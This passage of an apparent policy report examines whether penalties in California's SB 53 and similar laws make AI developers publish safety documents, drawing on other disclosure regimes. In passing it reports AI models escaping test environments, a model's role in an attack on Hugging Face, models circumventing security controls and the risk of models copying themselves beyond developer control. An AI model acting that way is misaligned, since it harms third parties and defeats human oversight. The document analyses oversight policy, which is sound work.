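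New York City's Local Law 144 is closer in subject. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit for race and sex bias, post the results on their websites and notify applicants. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that continued for a year could cost an employer up to $547,500.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports, a publication rate of about 5 percent, and 13 notices. The share of employers that obeyed the law is unknown, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it has enough influence on the hiring decision, and each employer judges that for itself. An employer with no audit online may be breaking the law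 or may not use a covered tool, an ambiguity that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

A longer search found more audits, but the overall result was similar. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits by early November 2024, from about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. The city kept no public register. Employers posted audits in different parts of their websites, and some later overwrote an old audit with a new one at the same address, which removed the earlier results.

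Local Law 144 also shows how liability can discourage publication. The law does not forbid biased tools, but a published audit that reveals bias could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant sue the employer for discrimination. US officials commonly suspect discrimination when one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the rate for the group selected most often. Wright and colleagues examined 386 such ratios in published audits and found only nine below 80 percent. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These findings are consistent with employers withholding unfavorable audits, although the researchers could not rule out that the employers in their sample had fairer tools.

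For an employer with a bad audit, L could far exceed the yearly maximum penalty. The chance of paying that penalty was also low, because the city relied on complaints. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller made test calls to the city's hotline about automated hiring tools, and 75 percent of them never reached the department responsible. That department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same 32. The department did not consult the city's technology office, and it has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

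Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes how some employers avoided the duty by giving up AI hiring tools, even with no enforcement. An AI developer can similarly avoid publishing an embarrassing test result in a transparency report by keeping the model for its own staff.

### Pay gaps and training data

Britain has had better results with a weaker sanction. Since 2017, employers in Great Britain with at least 250 staff have had to publish a few standard figures on the gap between men's and women's pay, on their own websites and on a government site. The regulations contain no fine, so the Equality and Human Rights Commission has to use its general powers, which can lead to a court order and a fine for disobeying it. After the first deadline, in spring 2018, the Commission wrote to late employers, threatening to use those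 powers. By August it had announced that every employer it had identified as covered, around 10,000 in all, had reported.

In March 2020 the government and the regulator suspended enforcement for that year because of the coronavirus pandemic, and far fewer employers reported. Some employers probably took the suspension as permission not to report, but others may have been unable to, because many offices had closed and payroll staff had other work. The drop is therefore not clear evidence that the threat of enforcement mattered.

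California's AB 2013, the training data law that xAI is challenging in court, covers some of the same companies as SB 53 and took effect on the same day. It has no penalty clause, although the Attorney General could try to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents. Anthropic's was the most detailed and tried to address every item the law lists, while Google published one brief statement to cover all its generative AI services. The three developers therefore chose between a full document and a vague one, as in the invented example above.

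### What separates high compliance from low

| Duty | Can outsiders tell who is covered? | Public register? | Maximum penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US clinical trials, all due results | Mostly | Yes | More than $10,000 a day | 40.9% on time and 63.8% at any time, by September 2019 |
| US trials behind neuropsychiatric drug approvals | Mostly | Yes | The same | 41 of 41 |
| New York City bias audits | No | No | $1,500 per violation per day | Found at 18 of 391 employers, compliance rate unknown |
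| British pay gap figures | Mostly, from staff numbers | Yes | None in the regulations themselves | All identified employers in the first year, after letters |

The maximum penalty does not explain these results. Two sets of trials under the same maximum had very different compliance rates, and British employers complied with regulations that contain no fine. The cases differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but compliance was high where a regulator could identify the organisations that owed a document and those organisations had reason to think it would act. The reason was a letter for British employers and probably a pending application for drug companies.

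The frontier AI laws share some of these advantages. Few companies must publish the documents, watchdogs follow those companies closely, and a missing framework is easy to notice. But outsiders often can't confirm that a developer is covered, which leaves room for null compliance. The clinical trials law reduces this problem by holding sponsors to the data they entered in the registry, even if it is out of date. New York's public list of companies that have filed an ownership statement could work similarly, because a company that files one has acknowledged that it is a large frontier developer. California has no such list but could create one cheaply by requiring each covered developer to declare itself every January.

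Compliance will probably vary by document. A developer gives up little by publishing a framework that contains no test results, and everyone can see when a framework is missing. A report of a serious incident could become evidence in a lawsuit, and often nobody outside the company knows that it is due. The legislatures lowered L for incident reports by exempting them from public-records requests, but developers still take a legal risk by putting the facts in writing. The formula therefore predicts that they will withhold incident reports most often.

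### What developers had published before 2026

The publication record under SB 53 looks good, but most of the large developers in it had published frameworks before the state could penalise anyone for not having one. The first framework appeared in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers that had published policies by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

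Most of them were keeping a voluntary promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four joined later. Twelve published policies from a group of twenty gives a rough idea of how often companies publish without a legal duty, though these companies volunteered and may have been keener than average. By the same count, eight companies, including the French developer Mistral, had not kept the promise after up to a year and a half.

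Legislators also tended to choose duties that developers already met. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's comparison of state bills with international rules, concludes that the modest approaches that became law mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. One would expect high compliance with such a law even without a penalty.

### What they have published since

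The fullest outside review of 2026 is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June. The institute, which campaigns for AI safety, asked seven outside experts to grade the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The institute urged the other four (Mistral and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) to publish one.

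All five companies with frameworks belong to American groups, and all four without are foreign. This difference cannot simply be credited to American law, because METR's list shows that the same five had frameworks in December 2025, before SB 53 and its penalties took effect. The missing frameworks also do not prove that any of the other four companies broke the law, because the institute did not test whether they met SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue.

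The reviewers thought the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Anthropic's framework received a B-minus, OpenAI's a C-plus, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C-minus and xAI's a D. These grades are experts' opinions of quality, and a developer can earn a D and still comply with SB 53, since the law does not require numerical thresholds. The grades fit the prediction that developers facing a modest penalty will publish something, though it may not be very informative. They may also reflect how hard it is to set a numerical threshold for an unfamiliar danger.

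Changes in the form of the documents are better evidence that the law had an effect. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and had revised it three times by July 2026. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, notes that the framework promises a list of changes with justifications within 30 days of any material update, in nearly the same words as the California statute. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, serves a similar purpose. Both companies already had voluntary frameworks and would have had little reason to write these documents without a legal duty. It is impossible to tell whether they would have written them if the duty had carried no penalty, and European rules were also pushing them to produce such documents.

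The record on transparency reports is harder to summarise. OpenAI and Google published cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two models involved in the February disputes, but calculating a compliance rate would require a list of every new or substantially modified frontier model, with its release date and an archived copy of its report. Outsiders can't calculate a rate for the confidential filings.

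#### Changes that readers can't see

Zhu's study suggests that readers may learn little from the justification SB 53 requires when a developer makes a material change to its framework. He collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever the companies published about each revision, and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He then checked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn of each material change.

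By his stricter measure, companies' accounts did not identify 64 percent of the changes. That measure counts a change as unidentified if the company mentions the subject without explaining what changed, for example by announcing that it has "updated" its thresholds. If such partial announcements count as disclosure, the figure falls to 30 percent. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Under the stricter measure, companies did not identify 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened a commitment.

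Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every change for each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 2.2 onwards, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. SB 53 would have required xAI to justify any that was material and came after the act took effect. Anthropic also withdrew the three earlier texts of its Frontier Compliance Framework from its website, so readers can't check its published list of changes against the old versions.

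Zhu's figures need some caution because a language model from Anthropic's own Claude family did the first round of coding, and no human apart from Zhu coded the changes independently. Many of the revisions came before SB 53, so they do not show that developers weakened their promises to avoid penalties. The study is more useful for redrafting the law. Legislators could replace the duty to justify a change with a duty to publish a marked-up copy alongside the revised document. The copy would take almost no work to prepare, and anyone could check whether a developer had published it.

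### How to test the penalty itself

The effect of the penalty is hard to separate from the effects of the legal duty and developers' existing habits. SB 53 allows one comparison, because small frontier developers must publish basic transparency reports but don't face the act's penalty. Researchers could compare how often companies just below and just above $500 million in revenue publish those reports on time, and could follow the same company as it crosses that threshold. But they would have very few companies to study, and growing companies also hire more lawyers, so the result would be suggestive at best.

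New York will offer another comparison from January 2027. A developer that already publishes for California will owe much the same documents in New York, but the maximum penalty for violations after the first will be $3 million instead of $1 million. If its documents become more detailed that month, either the higher maximum or New York's requirement for more detail could be the reason. Unchanged documents would be more informative, because they would suggest that neither change mattered much to the company.

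The first public penalty will give researchers their best opportunity to test whether penalties make developers publish. To use it, they would have to start saving copies of every developer's documents now and count the missing items, late reports and unexplained redactions. If other developers correct such failures in the weeks after the penalty, but not similar weaknesses that the law leaves unpunished, the penalty probably caused the change.

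## Testing whether disclosure penalties prevent safety failures

A large developer could publish every document SB 53 requires, on time and without a false statement, and still test a dangerous model in a badly secured environment. It would face a penalty under the act only if it broke a promise in its framework or failed to report an incident. If disclosure penalties make AI safer, they mostly do so indirectly, by changing how people inside and outside the company act.

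The effect of disclosure penalties on safety failures is very hard to measure. Catastrophes on the scale the act defines are so rare that a highly effective law and a useless one could produce the same record for years. It is easier to examine each way a document might lead to a safer model, ask what has to be true for it to work, and look at how older disclosure laws turned out.

### How a document could lead to a safer model

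Writing a framework can force a company to make decisions. It has to choose its capability thresholds before it can describe them, and it has to take a position on the risks of using an unreleased model internally, even if it has never considered them. These decisions help only if the people who write the framework can influence a launch, and if they write it before the company has settled its plans. Otherwise the legal department can describe what the engineers already do. The penalty probably adds little for the biggest developers, which had frameworks before SB 53. It may matter more for a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue and has never written a framework.

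The framework also turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, so the penalty applies directly to how the company treats its models. The penalty can change the company's behavior only if the promise is specific enough for a court to find a breach, somebody discovers the breach, and the company expects to lose more by breaking the promise than it saves.

Disclosure can also inform people who have some power over the developer. A bank choosing between two models could pick the one with better test results, an investor could ask why a safeguard is missing, and an engineer could turn down a job. This pressure works only if they read and understand the document and have an alternative, and if the developer notices why it is losing them. Customers exert the weakest pressure because a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people, so a customer who understands the risk may still buy the more capable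 and less safe model. Investors have more reason to care, since a disaster could wipe out the value of their shares.

A published safety framework can help people who sue after an injury. To win a negligence case, they have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that the precaution it skipped would have prevented the harm. The framework may prove that the developer knew about the danger and had itself identified a sensible precaution. American courts usually admit a company's own safety rules as evidence, though they don't treat them as decisive. The prospect of such a lawsuit makes a model safer only if the developer takes it seriously before anyone is hurt.

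Finally, reports can help governments write better rules. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) describe incident reporting as a way for the government to monitor and respond to new dangers. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make this their main case for the act in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait, and that SB 53 eases this problem by producing evidence. This works only if the reports cover the incidents that matter and the agency has staff who can interpret them.

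The most important evidence California has received so far came from Hugging Face and OpenAI, which disclosed the July attack themselves. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report it. State officials still proposed new rules within four months, so information can influence policy even when no penalty compels its disclosure. But officials cannot know how many similar incidents companies have not disclosed.

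### Pollution figures

The US Toxics Release Inventory is the best-known success for disclosure. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Manufacturers above a certain size must report each year how much they release of several hundred listed chemicals. The law originally allowed civil penalties of up to $25,000 a day for failing to report, but it did not limit the releases themselves. It therefore resembles SB 53, except that manufacturers report quantities in pounds, which anyone can compare.

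Reported releases fell by about 45 percent between 1988 and 1999, according to figures from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for the chemicals and industries it tracked throughout. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that on the day the first figures came out in June 1989, companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value relative to what movements in the wider market would have predicted. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose shares fell furthest later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

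This is fairly good evidence that disclosure can put pressure on a company through its investors, but weaker evidence that disclosure caused the whole 45 percent fall. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and an international treaty was phasing out some of the same chemicals. The companies with the most embarrassing figures may also have had the cheapest reductions left to make.

Some of the reductions may not have happened, because the companies estimated their own releases. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors. When companies reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones. For lead and nitric acid, the first digits of the reported numbers did not follow the pattern the researchers expected of real measurements, which suggests that some companies were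 guessing or falsifying their numbers.

Reporting thresholds can also exaggerate declines in releases. A plant whose use of a chemical drops just below the threshold no longer has to report it, so its releases disappear from the total even if they have hardly changed. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this could account for up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts during the 1990s.

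An AI developer has even more control over the figures it reports. It chooses the test, the threshold and often the outside evaluator, so its reported risk could fall because it switched to an easier test. Nobody has an equivalent of the EPA's air monitors. The nearest thing would be independent evaluators with access to the model.

### Restaurant grades

Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores rose, that customers' spending became more sensitive to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. For years the grading scheme was a popular example of disclosure protecting health.

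In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the health result using more hospital data and a second dataset of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness in Los Angeles would have fallen anyway. They also found the same apparent effect when they applied the same method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

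The re-analysis removes the best evidence that restaurant grades improved health. Higher inspection scores cannot replace that evidence, because inspectors may have become more lenient. Ho had already reported in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A.

California could make the same mistake in judging its next AI law. Developers disclosed an unusually high number of escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026. If a stricter law takes effect in 2027 and escapes become less common, legislators may credit the law when 2026 was just an exceptional year. A careful study would check whether escapes also fell at developers the law did not cover.

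### Who uses the information

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider doubt that mandated disclosure usually works. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that people ignore most disclosures because there are too many, each takes effort to understand, and readers often have little experience with the decision involved. They say legislators keep requiring disclosure because it looks cheap and offends few people. On this view, a disclosure law can do harm by making it look as if the government has dealt with a problem.

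In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful. They argue that disclosure works when people get information in a usable form as they make a choice, and when companies notice the changed choices and respond. A letter grade in a restaurant window meets the first condition well. They treated the Los Angeles restaurant grades as a leading success, so the later re-analysis weakens their case, but their conditions are still a sensible checklist.

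The two books disagree less about frontier AI than one might expect. Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mainly about ordinary people, such as patients and borrowers, facing unfamiliar decisions. Very few ordinary users will read a 60-page framework, but the Midas Project read OpenAI's closely enough to accuse the company of breaching it. Specialists can read these documents for everyone else, as financial analysts do with company accounts.

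People who read a developer's safety documents still need a way to affect the developer. A watchdog that finds a weak safeguard can write to the Attorney General or talk to a journalist, but only customers can cancel their contracts. Legislators could make disclosures more useful to large business customers by requiring a short standard table of tests, results and missing safeguards. The table would make developers' choices easier to compare, but it would not require developers to make better ones.

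### Complying with a weak framework

A developer can promise very little and still comply with SB 53, as long as it keeps its promises. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates the final act against ten principles for governing AI, scoring it "partial" on three and "vague" or "absent" on the other seven. The analysis concludes that the act "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

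That conclusion is slightly too harsh, because developers must also follow their frameworks and report what happened when they applied them to a model. The ratings also depend on the principles Stanford chose. For example, the act loses points for having no rules on intellectual property in training data, though such rules would do little to prevent a catastrophe. But the central criticism is sound, because SB 53 gives a court no basis for ruling that a developer's threshold for biological weapons is too high.

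Supporters can reply that outsiders can at least see a weak framework and compare it with a rival's. The Future of Life Institute has already graded the main frameworks. New York also requires more detail, which may expose gaps that California's wording leaves hidden. However, a poor grade may embarrass a company, but it doesn't stop the company from selling its models.

### Defensive documents

If any sentence in a safety document can be used as evidence against the company, its lawyers will remove the most useful ones, and the public will learn less than it did when publication was voluntary. For example, a safety researcher might want to write that a test was inadequate and that the team disagreed about the result, but a lawyer may prefer "we conducted appropriate evaluations".

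The record so far is mixed. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI admitted the weaknesses of its tests in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, so the risk of a penalty evidently did not stop the company from disclosing them. But the Midas Project used those admissions against OpenAI, and other developers may have concluded that they should disclose less.

Legislators can reduce developers' caution about what they write by having them give candid detail to a regulator in confidence and publish a shorter version, as the EU's Code of Practice largely does. They could also treat a developer's admission that its tests have limits as a reason for a lower penalty. Developers would still be somewhat cautious, because neither change would protect them from private lawsuits if someone obtained the document through discovery.

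### A small penalty beside a large gain

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $1.67 billion a month. Suppose skipping a promised safeguard lets it release a model a month early and raises that month's revenue by 2 percent, or about $33 million. Even if only a tenth of that is profit, the company gains about $3.3 million, more than three times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. At the earlier example's 14.4 percent chance of a sanction, the expected penalty is $144,000, and the gain is about 23 times that amount.

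OpenAI has provided some support for this objection. After the Hugging Face attack, the company said that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI gave no figure, but engineering work that delays frontier research at a company of that size must cost far more than $1 million.

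The penalty is only part of what a company risks. After a judgment against it, the company could also lose government contracts, upset its staff and face a larger suit under general law that uses the judgment as evidence. OpenAI also paid for the new safeguards without any penalty forcing it to. These other losses may well be enough to make a company keep its promises when it is under close scrutiny after a public failure. But a maximum penalty of $1 million gives a company little reason to keep an expensive promise if it expects nobody to find out.

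### A penalty for silence and the cost of a catastrophe

SB 53 counts more than $1 billion in property damage as a catastrophe. The maximum penalty for hiding a test that revealed such a danger is $1 million. This may seem absurdly small, since the company could earn that much in half an hour.

A penalty for concealment should reflect how much the concealment raises the chance of a catastrophe, rather than the full damage a catastrophe would cause. If withholding a test result raises the chance of $1 billion in damage by one in a thousand, the expected harm is $1 million. Polinsky and Shavell's basic rule divides that harm by the chance of being penalised, so a developer with a 14.4 percent chance should face a penalty of about $6.9 million. If the added chance of damage is one in a hundred, the penalty rises to about $69 million. Omitting a list of languages adds almost no risk, so the penalty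 for it would be close to zero.

Nobody can estimate these probabilities with much confidence, and deaths make the true figures higher. The calculation still rebuts the claim that no penalty for silence could ever be large enough. It also supports setting a much higher maximum for concealing evidence of danger than for a late or untidy report. But the penalty can't stop a company that discloses a danger and goes ahead anyway.

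### Whether promises have become vaguer

Penalizing developers for breaking precise commitments gives them a reason to make vaguer ones. Several frameworks have become less precise since SB 53 took effect, most prominently Anthropic's.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

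In the new policy and its announcement, Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also argued that governments had acted slowly and that a company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. The new version commits Anthropic less to stopping and more to reporting, adding a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. Anthropic did not attribute the change to SB 53.

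The timing alone does not show that SB 53 led Anthropic to drop its pause pledge, and there are two good reasons to doubt that the penalty did. Anthropic had already written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, so the pledge was probably not in the document the state could enforce. The company could also have kept the pledge in its voluntary policy at less legal risk, although breaking it might still have led to a claim that the company had misled the public.

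Developers were also loosening their promises before SB 53 existed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made a similar argument ten months later. In April 2025, California could not penalise either company for breaching its framework, so competition is enough to explain both changes.

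KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. All four compete with one another and are subject to SB 53, so researchers cannot use this finding to separate the law's effect from that of competition.

OpenAI adopted the more loosely worded Frontier Governance Framework as its statutory document a few months after the Midas Project accused it of a breach. This is better evidence for the objection, because a company worried about penalties would do exactly this. But the new document also had to fit European rules, and a text written for several legal systems tends to be general. OpenAI also kept its older promise outside the statutory document. In September it wrote that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard,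 "as required per our preparedness framework" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

The penalty's most likely effect is that companies put their precise promises in a voluntary document and their general ones in the document the state can enforce. The public can still read both, but only breaking the general promises clearly carries a penalty. Legislators could close this gap by making any published safety commitment about catastrophic risk part of the statutory framework. Companies might then publish fewer voluntary commitments, which would be a real loss.

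A company's promises are an imperfect guide to what it does. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that in late November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for stricter rules and pointed to their own recent decisions to pause the testing and release of some models. Anthropic therefore paused some work after dropping its general pledge to pause, and it would face no penalty if it decided not to pause next time.

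A researcher could test the objection by comparing how specific each company's statutory and voluntary documents are before and after the first public penalty for a framework breach. If only the statutory documents become vaguer, the penalty would be the likely cause.

### Remedies beyond disclosure

Of the main alternatives, disclosure penalties and licences can take effect before anyone is hurt, while liability relies mostly on companies fearing a future lawsuit.

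| Remedy | What triggers it | What the state or claimant needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure penalty | A missing or false document, or a broken promise | The document and evidence of what happened | A developer can disclose a danger and proceed |
| Liability for harm | An injury or loss | Proof that the model caused it | Damages may exceed everything the company owns |
| Binding safety standard | Conduct below the standard | A standard and a way to test against it | The standard may be wrong or out of date |
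| Licence | Starting work or releasing a model without permission | Staff who can judge applications | Delay, and large discretion for officials |
| Power to halt | Evidence of imminent danger | Early information and a means of stopping the model | It may come too late |

#### Liability for harm

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took reasonable care. Claimants do not have to argue about what a good sandbox looks like, and the developer has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. Disclosure does not give the developer that reason. SB 1047 would have made developers' legal liability clearer, and Tech Policy Press criticised California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI for omitting liability.

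Strict liability works badly for the largest disasters. If a company worth $20 billion causes $100 billion in damage, it can pay at most a fifth of the cost, so it has too little reason to prevent the disaster. Legislators could require insurance, but insurers would have to price an event with no history. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, warns that the rule might not work, could restrict open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last effect seems plausible, since a developer that has to pay for customers' mistakes may prefer to run the service itself.

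#### Binding standards

A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the US Senate in September to let the government, rather than AI companies, set mandatory safety standards. The signatories argued that transparency "will continue to fall short" without such standards. A binding standard would address the problem of weak frameworks because developers could no longer choose their own minimum.

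To set a minimum safety requirement, officials must also know what it should be. A rule that every developer must run a particular cyber test could become useless within a year, and companies might train models to pass the test. SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to developers partly for this reason. A middle course is to specify the result, such as preventing a model under test from reaching outside systems, and let developers choose the method. OpenAI's requests to California come close to this.

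On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used a LinkedIn post to call for amendments to SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes two requests. Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that might get past another organisation's security "and compromise the third party's confidential information", and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models could not get around internal controls. OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

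Because of the word "and", the first request might not cover a model that broke into a hospital's computers and shut them down without compromising any confidential information. In his broader September statement, Lehane proposes that a developer give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security its model circumvents, if the model materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. Under that rule, Hugging Face would have been entitled to notice from OpenAI.

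Legislators who added OpenAI's duties to SB 53 would also have to amend its penalty clause. The clause covers four listed failures, and failing to monitor a model during training is not one of them. Without an amendment, a developer could ignore the added duties and not face the act's penalty.

OpenAI's motives give some reason for wariness. The company had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and Darren Kimura, the head of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could become a "moat" protecting established developers from smaller ones. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary. Legislators could reduce the disadvantage to smaller developers by applying the duties only to large frontier developers, though a small company's model can escape too.

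#### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer has to satisfy an official before it starts training or releases a model, so the state does not have to discover a violation afterwards. Licensing also makes the official responsible for a launch that goes wrong, which encourages caution and delay.

Recent federal policy illustrates the danger of licensing without clear rules. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licence. But that month the government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies, apparently at the government's request. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member, describes this as a licensing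 system in practice, in which nobody knows what a company must do to pass. The post carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views.

Legislators who want to require a licence should first publish the test for getting one. A lighter option is to require companies to notify officials. The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) summarises a proposed ballot initiative under which companies would submit safety plans to a seven-member commission and tell it before expanding a system's capabilities. Notice gives officials time to object, but this only helps if they have some power to act on their objections.

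#### California's November recommendations

California may soon consider several of these remedies together. In September Newsom ordered two state agencies to propose changes to the law, including some measures from the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' report came out in November.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California, summarizes proposals for the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. These proposals would replace the central feature of SB 53, under which each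 developer sets its own standard.

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists further recommendations that would strengthen disclosure itself:

- Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and would have to report more kinds of incident.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
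- The state would license auditors and could revoke a licence for lack of independence or expertise.
- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

The report also suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to developers. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that hire them. Assigning auditors would remove much of that pressure, though a developer could still make an unwelcome auditor's work difficult.

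The shutdown power needs the most careful drafting. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control to order a shutdown. They would have to use the least restrictive sufficient measure and lift the order when the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened.

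These limits address much of the worry about arbitrary shutdowns. They don't help if the model has copied itself to computers the developer doesn't control, or if the developer has released the weights and thousands of people are running them. A mistaken order could also cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on the model. Developers would therefore need a tested way to stop one function or one group of agents without shutting everything down.

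The proposal revives an idea that legislators had largely abandoned. A CSIS comparison running to June 2026 found that the shutdown requirement had been among SB 1047's most controversial provisions and that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contained one. Opinion has shifted since the summer's incidents, in California and elsewhere. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed a power to stop, independent verification and liability among the gaps in British oversight.

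The California recommendations bind no one until the Legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Tam's *United States* notes that bipartisan proposals in Congress for audits, evaluations before deployment and shutdown mechanisms have not become law. One draft would also block state laws on AI development for three years.

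Disclosure penalties would matter more if officials had the power to halt a model, because they can't order a shutdown in time if the developer hides the first signs of trouble. A 48-hour reporting deadline is also too slow for agents that can break into a company within hours. If legislators create this power, they should require developers to report any continuing loss of control immediately and set a much higher maximum penalty for concealing one.
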